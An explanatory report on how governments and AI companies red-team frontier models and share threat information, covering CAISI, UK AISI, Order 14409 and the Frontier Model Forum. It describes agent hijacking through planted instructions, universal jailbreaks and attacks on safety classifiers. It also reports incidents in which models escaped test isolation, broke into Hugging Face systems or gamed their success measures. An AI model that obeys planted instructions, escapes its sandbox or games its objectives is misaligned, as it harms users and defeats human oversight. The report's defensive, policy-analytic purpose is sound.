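# Red-teaming services and threat-sharing programmes for frontier AI: how they are organised and what they have achieved

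## What are AI red-teaming and threat sharing, and how are they meant to prevent incidents?

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it or trying to make it misbehave, as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses before real adversaries do. Threat sharing means that an organisation tells others about the flaws, attacks and attackers it has come across. Governments and AI companies now do both for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Both practices, and much of their vocabulary, come from computer security.

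### The basic terms

An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as a scored set of virology questions. Red-teaming is adversarial evaluation, in which testers change their approach and try again when one trick fails. Testers often target safeguards, which are measures to stop people misusing a model, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent, such as a request for a scene in a novel that gets the model to reveal those instructions.

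In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in the material an AI agent works on. An agent is a model that acts for a user with tools such as email, a browser or a command line. The attack is possible because the agent usually receives its developer's instructions and the material for the job as a single input. For example, an email might contain an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger, and the assistant might read it while sorting the inbox and send the files.

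An experiment in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* illustrates the difference between a fixed test and red-teaming. It was run by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test from ETH Zurich in which an agent works on a legitimate task in a simulated office, bank, travel service or chat workspace and encounters a planted instruction. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had done well against known attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks on one set of office tasks and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

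Repeated attempts also helped the attackers. On a selection of five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. The model is long out of date, and the percentages are no guide to current agents. The gap between 11% and 81% is still worth remembering, because a good score on a fixed list of attacks can simply mean that the list is old.

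The remaining terms are older than AI. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or an AI system that an attacker could use. For example, a website might let a visitor read other customers' records by changing a number in the address. Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave, such as the internet addresses a criminal group uses. Coordinated disclosure means telling a product's maker about a flaw privately, so that it can prepare a fix before the flaw becomes public. A researcher who finds a flaw in a browser, for instance, would tell the browser's maker and publish only after the update ships.

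A security incident is an event in which someone compromises or misuses a system, or in which the system escapes its limits. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models got around isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports. A flaw is a weakness that could lead to such an event. Programmes can count flaws much more easily than they can count the incidents they have prevented.

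### Three problems that people run together

"AI security" can refer to flaws in AI systems, to attacks that people carry out with AI or that AI carries out by itself, or to flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. Different people have to act in each case. For example, an AI developer can retrain a model that is vulnerable to a jailbreak, but it cannot repair a hospital's scheduling software.

Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish the first two by whether AI is the object or the subject. AI is the object when someone attacks it, for instance by feeding it malicious inputs, poisoning its training data or stealing the model. Their working definition of such an incident is wider than the one above because it includes events that "imminently" jeopardise a system as well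 as those that already have. AI is the subject when its use or failure causes harm. Their examples of this include a state that runs hacking operations through several accounts with an AI provider, and a model that games the measure of success its developers gave it.

Flaws that AI finds in ordinary software fit neither category. The AI is working as intended, and the flaw may have been in a browser or a payment system for years. It becomes an AI problem because models can find flaws very quickly, for both defenders and attackers. The nearest official parallel to this threefold split is the draft Cyber AI Profile that NIST released in December 2025, which separates securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The match is loose because cyber defence covers much more than finding bugs.

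Different programmes go with each problem:

- Red-teaming of safeguards and agents, by companies and by government institutes, looks for flaws in AI systems.
- Tests of dangerous capabilities estimate how much help a model would give an attacker, and exchanges of threat intelligence help likely victims to recognise attacks.
- Gold Eagle, the US federal clearinghouse that opened in July 2026, handles flaws in ordinary software.

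The Frontier Model Forum, the non-profit through which leading developers warn one another, covers weaknesses in models, threats to models and dangerous capabilities, so it belongs to both of the first two groups. Real events can also belong to both, as when a flaw in an AI agent lets someone hijack it and use it to carry out an attack.

### From a flaw to a prevented incident

All these programmes rely on the same chain of cause and effect. Someone finds a flaw or notices an attack and reports it to a person who can act. That person fixes it, and others who face the same danger hear about it, so fewer incidents occur. For example, if a red-teamer finds a phrasing that gets past one company's filter, the company retrains the filter and alerts its competitors, who then block the phrasing too.

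Prevention can fail at the first step because testers miss the flaw, as a fixed test of the Claude agent would have done, or because they never get access to the model. In the United States, this access is governed by Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order provides for a classified process to decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. They may also decline, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared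 in September.

Fear of the consequences is the main reason reporting breaks down. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, argues that sharing quickly loses its value once participants expect it to bring regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, relays a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank reporting its vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or litigation. A 2015 federal law protects companies from liability for some kinds of sharing, but it is due to lapse on 11 December 2026. On 12 November, the White House's AI task force discussed ways to get operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report without fear of legal consequences, but EconoTimes's account of the discussion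 mentions no new rule or protection.

A report can also be received but have no effect. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this can happen when definitions are so broad that important reports are hard to find among trivial ones, or when the authorities that receive reports lack the staff to act on them.

Someone then has to fix the flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, and that the administration had not named the agency in charge of daily operations. Flaws in AI models are also often harder to fix than ordinary software bugs. A programmer can often remove a bug by changing a few lines, but training a model to resist one jailbreak may leave the underlying weakness in place. The upgraded Claude model resisted earlier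 hijacking attacks far better than its predecessor, but testers still succeeded with attacks they built for it.

Information about a flaw may also fail to reach people who need it. The Frontier Model Forum has so far piloted its exchange among six companies: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things, and that it intended to bring in other frontier developers. A developer outside the group has to discover the same jailbreaks for itself. The US government normally deals with companies that run power grids, banks and hospitals through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). But the White House task force's public plans have left CISA out, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*,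 that the group could have trouble working with those companies as a result.

Finding a flaw and telling organisations about the fix may still not reduce incidents. Attackers may have already used the flaw, or may switch to another that defenders have not found, and organisations can take months to install the fix.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Policy debates tend to treat "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" as the same thing. The Frontier Model Forum distinguished them in its slides for the NIST workshop of 14 May 2026. The comparison below follows the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a title shared by the slides and its issue brief.

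| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Two-way or many-way | One-way, typically from industry to an authority | Two-way or many-way |
| Participants | Industry, researchers, government | The company that reports; regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

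Suppose a developer discovers that a customer has used its model to break into networks. Describing the customer's methods to rival developers is information sharing. Notifying a regulator, usually because a law or an agreement requires it, is incident reporting. Closing the account, tracing the damage and helping the victims is incident response. The Forum thinks near misses fit best under sharing, because they rarely meet the threshold for a formal report, but sharing them can still warn others of something worse.

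The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will tell competitors less about problems if doing so automatically triggers a duty to tell a regulator. This is plausible, though the Forum represents the firms that would bear the duties. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that voluntary sharing between AI companies and the federal government already faces hurdles and will probably prove insufficient as the companies have more to lose by being open. It recommends that officials have a plan ready for compulsory sharing and testing in case voluntary efforts fail. The two positions are partly compatible, since a government could require reports of serious incidents and still protect informal exchange about everything else.

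### Where the practices came from

Red teams began in the military. In American war games of the Cold War, a red team played the Soviet side so that planners faced an opponent trying to win. The idea had spread to computer security by the early 1970s, when the US government had small "tiger teams" try to break into its own machines. In a 1974 study, Paul Karger and Roger Schell found ways past the protections of Multics, an operating system designed with unusual care for security. Formal threat sharing came later. In May 1998 President Clinton signed a directive that encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), through which companies in one industry could warn each other of attacks. Financial firms opened theirs in 1999, and other sectors followed. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an ISAC for AI,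 which Cybersecurity Dive noted would be the first without a sector of its own.

Both traditions reached frontier AI in 2023. Leading developers launched the Frontier Model Forum that July with a mandate to build trusted channels for information about AI risks, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In August, more than 2,000 people took part in a public exercise, supported by the White House, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, where they tried to make chatbots from eight companies misbehave. In November, the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes within days of each other. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became CAISI that June. Public contests have continued. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws on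 one that involved both institutes, several AI companies and the security firm Gray Swan.

American policy has moved away from compulsion. President Biden's order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. Order 14409 brought back federal testing, but made it voluntary for developers. When the White House presented a further order and an accord with industry on 29 September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

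### The main bodies in late 2026

The newest body is the White House task force. President Trump announced it in early October as the "Super Intelligence Force" (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*), and it had adopted its charter by mid-month (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Several agencies share responsibility for Gold Eagle. Order 14409 required the Treasury to form it in consultation with other agencies, and the White House (2026) lists the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as partners in the launch.

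| Body | What it does | Is taking part voluntary? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Tests frontier models, chiefly for national security risks | Yes, for developers |
| UK AISI | Tests frontier models and their safeguards | Yes, for developers |
| National Security Agency (US) | Decides which models count as covered frontier models | Yes, developers choose whether to submit a model |
| Gold Eagle (US) | Collects and ranks software flaws, coordinates scanning and fixes | Yes |
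| CISA (US) | Directs the cyber defence of civilian federal systems, offers services to infrastructure operators | Its directives bind civilian federal agencies; operators choose whether to use its services |
| White House AI task force (US) | Coordinates federal dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society | Yes, for companies |
| Frontier Model Forum | Carries warnings about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities between member companies | Yes |
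| Sector ISACs | Exchange threat intelligence within an industry | Generally yes |
| Private testers such as Gray Swan | Red-team models and agents, and run public contests | Yes, by contract or agreement |

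## How do governments get access to frontier models and test them?

No US federal or British law requires developers to give the government a frontier model for testing before release. Government testers see most unreleased models because the developers have agreed to give them access. Testers can also buy access to models that are on sale, or download a model if its developer publishes the weights (the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it).

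Governments can download models with public weights without anyone's consent, so this is the natural route for testing Chinese models. NIST's list of CAISI publications includes assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and of two Z.ai models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, all of which have public weights. However, testers get access no earlier than everyone else, including attackers. Buying models gives a government some leverage, because an agency can turn down a model that does badly. CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration to support evaluations during procurement. But a model on sale is usually finished, so a government needs an agreement with the developer to test a model while the developer can still easily change it.

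### The American agreements

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed the first two agreements, which were memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release and provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for telling the public about the testing.

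On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

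NIST did not list the clauses that changed, but its two announcements, neither of which mentions Meta, differ in emphasis. The 2024 announcement is mostly about safety risks and ways to reduce them. The 2026 announcement is about national security and international competition, and in it NIST also says that the agreements support testing in classified environments.

TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered agencies on 29 September to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's website now calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

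### What testers receive, and what a developer can refuse

Developers frequently give CAISI a version of a model with reduced safeguards or none, because safeguards hide what a model can do. When testers try to find out whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, for example, the public version will refuse many of their questions, so the test mostly measures refusals. A version without safeguards shows what the model knows, which is roughly what an attacker would get from a successful jailbreak or stolen weights. Testers also need the public version, to find out how hard the safeguards are to get past.

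Internal documents help government testers decide where to look. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given American and British government red-teamers details of how its safeguards worked and of known weaknesses. NIST's 2026 announcement does not mention such documents, so it is unclear whether the newer agreements entitle CAISI to them.

CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to draw on expertise from across government. A tester may need secret knowledge to judge, for example, whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerously accurate, and the people who have that knowledge tend to work at national laboratories. The taskforce started in November 2024 with members from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. Evaluators from other agencies can take part in CAISI's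 tests and regularly give it feedback through the taskforce.

Developers can refuse government testing, since CAISI's mandate, set out on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is to establish "voluntary agreements". A company that has signed can also decline to act on what the testers find. The 2026 announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements", and neither announcement mentions a power to delay a release, demand a fix or penalise a company that withdraws. CAISI's influence therefore depends on companies wanting the information, and perhaps on their reluctance to explain later why they ignored a warning.

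### Section 3 of Order 14409

Order 14409 created a second route in June 2026 and gave security agencies a leading part in it. Section 3 of the order, as published on the White House website, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set it up. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

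The agencies had to develop a classified benchmarking process to score models' skill at cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other officials from the Department of War. The order does not require the NSA director to consult Commerce.

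The order covers models based only on their cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but exceptional at designing pathogens would fall outside it, even though CAISI's mandate names biosecurity and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity.

Section 3 then describes what a willing developer can do. Imagine a company that is still training a model and plans to give it to a few banks and power companies first, so that they can find flaws in their own systems before the public gets it. The company can proceed as follows:

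1. It asks the government whether the unfinished model counts as covered.
2. If the model does, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before the banks and power companies receive it. Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property apply to that access.
3. The company and the government work together to choose the "trusted partners" that get early access, in this case the banks and power companies.

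The 30-day period ends when the model is released to these partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offered the government three days would still comply. An earlier draft reportedly provided for 90 days. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to reveal the risks. Red-teaming could well run out of time, because testers have to develop attacks for the specific model.

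The section does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting, so a developer can skip all the steps above. A developer that goes through them still does not need the government's approval to release its model.

The detailed August framework was still unpublished in September, so what it added to the order is mostly unknown outside the government and the companies involved. The order does not specify what happens if a developer disputes the NSA's decision, what the agencies do when a test goes badly, or how they divide the work with CAISI. It also provides no new money. Five Democratic senators pressed the administration on such matters in a letter in early August. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) announced the letter and called the government's standards for judging a model's national security risk "opaque".

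### How voluntary is voluntary?

On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed the order, his administration used export controls, rather than the order, to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which imposes an export licensing requirement on one company without a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before exporting or transferring the models to any foreign person, and calls the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented.

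Reuters (2026) saw a copy of the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that Commerce had sent the letter.

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to be sure of complying with the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter had not ordered it to switch the models off for Americans. By the end of June, Commerce had authorised release to specific trusted partners.

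Order 14409 did not prohibit the letter, because its bar on licensing applies only to what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority for the letter plausible but the facts unclear.

The episode makes it less clear that developers are free to refuse testing. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had described the testing framework as "voluntary in form", with considerable official machinery behind it. A company can still turn the testers away, but it now knows that the same government can restrict its product at short notice. That might encourage companies to cooperate, in the hope that officials who understand a model will be less alarmed by it. It might also make them wary, since a test result could become the grounds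 for a restriction. Anthropic faced a restriction even though it had been sharing models with government testers under an agreement since 2024.

### How the British institute differs

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISI, it relies on developers' consent and cannot block a release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes UK AISI as the British government's primary office for overseeing frontier AI. This is the main difference in mandate, since American testing is split between CAISI, which leads unclassified evaluations, and the agencies behind the NSA's classified benchmark.

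CAISI also has tasks that are in tension with neutral testing. It is charged with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring that the US dominates international standards. UK AISI has a broader research programme, including work on whether AI systems could escape human control.

The British institute has had far more money of its own. In 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress allotted up to $10 million to the American institute for 2024. The figures are for different years, so the comparison is rough. The American figure also leaves out the NSA and the national laboratories, whose experts contribute to American testing.

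Money is still a problem for CAISI. FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that the government struggles to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. He said that an organisation able to attract them "does require resources". A bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, would put CAISI into law. Without a statute, an administration can reshape it as it likes, and the current administration has renamed it twice.

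The two institutes often work together. They jointly tested an unreleased model in 2024, and NIST lists another joint evaluation in summer 2026. But the most capable models mostly come from American companies, so British access depends partly on American policy. The June letter covered all foreign nationals wherever they were, including British government testers.

The institutes also differ in how much they publish, and UK AISI is the more open of the two. In a 2024 statement of its approach, it said it would publish selected results but withhold proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare their models for the tests.

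### Classified or public testing?

The main argument for classified testing is that detailed cyber results could help criminals. A report detailed enough for other experts to check might explain how a model broke into a certain kind of network. Test questions also lose their value once they are public, because they can end up in the training data for later models. A developer that knew the exact threshold for a covered frontier model might also train its model to score just below it.

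Critics of secrecy respond that outsiders can't tell whether the tests are any good. For example, if CAISI had classified its experiment on agent hijacking instead of publishing it, other testers might still be trusting scores from old lists of attacks. A secret threshold also makes it hard for honest developers to plan, since the order has the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

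Members of both parties in Congress have taken up the second argument. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director and to Kratsios about press reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd (2026) relied on those reports and cited no official order. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) states that the purpose of resuming publication is to keep America's competitive edge.

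CAISI has still published a fair amount since then. NIST's list includes the two assessments of Z.ai's models, the joint evaluation with UK AISI, advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things.

The same list, however, contains results for only a handful of models, while CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. The government was already withholding most of its results before the order introduced a classified benchmark. Moving cyber tests to the NSA makes it less likely that the public will see the results.

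Working attacks and test questions need to be kept secret. It is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which companies took part, how many days the testers had, or whether a company fixed the problems they found. Publishing those facts would let outsiders judge the programme.

They matter more because CAISI's independence is in question. Transformer reports that in April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, and attributes the move partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In an August letter, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained of a "climate of unpredictable leadership" at the centre (Khanna (2026)). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked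 to report informally to a White House office. None of this proves that anyone has altered a test result, but if someone did pressure the testers, a classified result would be harder to challenge than a published one.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Most recently, the administration has chosen to rely on the companies through a voluntary accord, which the president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord commits the companies to internal controls, an independent external auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". TechSpot notes that companies appear free to choose their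 own evaluators and keep the findings private, and that the accord sets no penalty for breaking it.

An auditor of this kind checks whether a company's controls work as intended, whereas CAISI's national security tests assess what malicious users could do with a model. A company could have excellent controls and still produce a model that the NSA would want to examine before anyone else received it.

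Some senators want the government to do more of the testing itself. On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles for AI legislation that include a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Six days later, she and Mike Rounds, the Republican chair of the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the White House's AI task force.

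CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that senators wrote to the administration urging it to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing. The senators cited "tens of thousands of incidents" in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their test environments, got around safeguards or behaved in other unexpected ways. Companies and researchers were still examining all of these incidents.

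In the passages of the letter released in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, the senators also ask the administration to ensure CAISI has the budget and expertise to keep up with new models. They want CAISI, the Department of Energy and the national laboratories to be able to test independently for serious national security risks, with qualified private testers supplementing the government's capacity.

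Testing capacity matters as much as the legal power to require tests. If the law required a government test before every major release, a small staff could become a bottleneck, and officials would be under pressure to approve models without proper scrutiny. Even a large, expert staff can do little if a developer refuses to take part. The voluntary system has the advantage that companies hand over versions without safeguards and can talk frankly about weaknesses. A legal duty might make them more guarded, though a statute could require access and still protect what companies tell the testers.

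Order 14409 cannot make testing compulsory, because section 3 does not authorise mandatory preclearance, but Congress could. The options the Congressional Research Service lists for Congress include the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356), which would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers security testing of frontier models.

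## What have government testers found, and was it fixed?

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is the best-documented case of a government tester finding a flaw and a company fixing it. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, uses a web browser and other software on its user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version.

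The testers found two new vulnerabilities that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. For example, the attacker might have read and sent email from the account of someone who had only asked the agent to compare hotel prices.

CAISI at first thought the two flaws were useless to attackers because OpenAI's other protections would block them. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking in a proof of concept (a working demonstration of the attack) that succeeded about half the time. CAISI's team included specialists in AI, who might never have found the flaws on their own, and specialists in ordinary software security, who might otherwise have dismissed them.

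CAISI reported the attack immediately and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. OpenAI could probably act that quickly because it runs the product on its own computers, so one repair protects every user at once. OpenAI did not say whether CAISI tried the attack again after the fix, and it did not mention any real attackers using the flaws.

In earlier experiments, CAISI had tested what an attacker could gain by hijacking a Claude agent. The testers added new malicious tasks, and the agent often complied when told to run an untrusted program, send out a large amount of the user's data, or email personalised phishing messages to the user's contacts.

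### OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse

Safeguards that limit what a model will tell people have taken longer to repair. In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

OpenAI gave the institute much more access than customers get. The testers received prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for dangerous conversations. OpenAI switched off individual protections so the testers could probe the others, and it stopped its system from banning their accounts.

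The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a jailbreak that extracts the answer to a single question about a virus may not help an attacker much, while a universal jailbreak would help with all of the steps.

UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described gaps in the configuration of OpenAI's product that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, and others described universal jailbreaks that defeated the monitors. OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its classifiers, the AI filters that flag dangerous content. It did not publish a severity rating or repair time for any of the reports. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI returned after the fixes to attack the strengthened prototypes.

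According to OpenAI, UK AISI thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, universal attacks on the full system required sophisticated techniques, and developing them triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that it would probably detect a real attacker through its monitoring and eventually ban them.

This seems reasonable for an attacker with one account, but less convincing for one who spreads the attempts over many accounts or develops most of the attack on another company's model. The tests couldn't resolve this because OpenAI had turned the bans off.

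### Anthropic's classifiers

CAISI and UK AISI both tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that check what users send to a model and what it writes back. They tested several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and continued afterwards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers received internal documents, early prototypes, models with protection ranging from none to full, and the classifiers' live scores. The scores show a tester whether a failed attack came close, which a real attacker normally has to guess.

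Government testers found that planted text could get harmful content past Anthropic's early classifiers entirely, and Anthropic patched this flaw. The classifiers also missed some disguised requests, and Anthropic improved their detection. One universal jailbreak exposed a weakness so general that Anthropic restructured the safeguards instead of blocking that single attack. The testers also built a system that improves attacks automatically, and it had recently turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published its account in September 2025.

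Anthropic did not say how long repairs took. It kept giving the institutes its latest systems, so they could retest, but it did not report whether any of the old attacks still worked.

The company has since published stronger results from its own programme. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version that went through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. No attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. The filters refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which matters because a company is likely to weaken a filter that keeps blocking honest customers. These results are good evidence that the classifiers improved, but they do not show whether the government's 2025 attacks would still succeed. Requiring answers to all eight questions also sets a high bar for attackers, who could do harm with answers to five or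 six.

### How much effort does it take to defeat a safeguard?

UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. For its main published comparison, in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute tested two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert defeated the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The newer system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

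That is roughly a 40-fold increase. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown it, because UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so both systems would have failed.

Seven hours is still only about a working day, so the improvement would hardly delay a well-funded group with its own experts. The institute expects a novice to need far longer, which probably keeps out many people who would try a trick they found online.

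The increase also comes from one pair of systems in one of the best-defended areas. UK AISI found that basic, publicly available jailbreaks worked on other recent systems. It attributes most of the variation between systems to how much work each company puts into its defences and which products it chooses to protect. Even a well-defended model was often much easier to jailbreak for purposes other than biological misuse, partly because some filters cover only that subject. More capable models were not reliably safer either. In a public contest, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models withstood attacks.

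Automation may make expert hours a less useful measure. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert might spend weeks building such a tool, but each new attack could then take very little human time.

Companies also publish refusal rates. SecurityWeek reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreak attempts in the company's tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker needs only one attempt that works and can keep trying. A model could therefore do well on refusal rate and badly on expert hours.

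### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent for everyone in a day. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can publish a better version but cannot withdraw the old one. Users can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

CAISI's evaluation of three DeepSeek models, published in September 2025, found serious weaknesses of this kind. Agents running on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times more likely to follow planted malicious instructions than agents running on the American models tested. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The hijacking result is a useful warning to businesses, which can add their own filters, but the jailbreak result is harder to act on because a criminal who downloads the model will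 not add any.

Later evaluations focus on what Chinese models can do for an attacker. In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The tests included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading US models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

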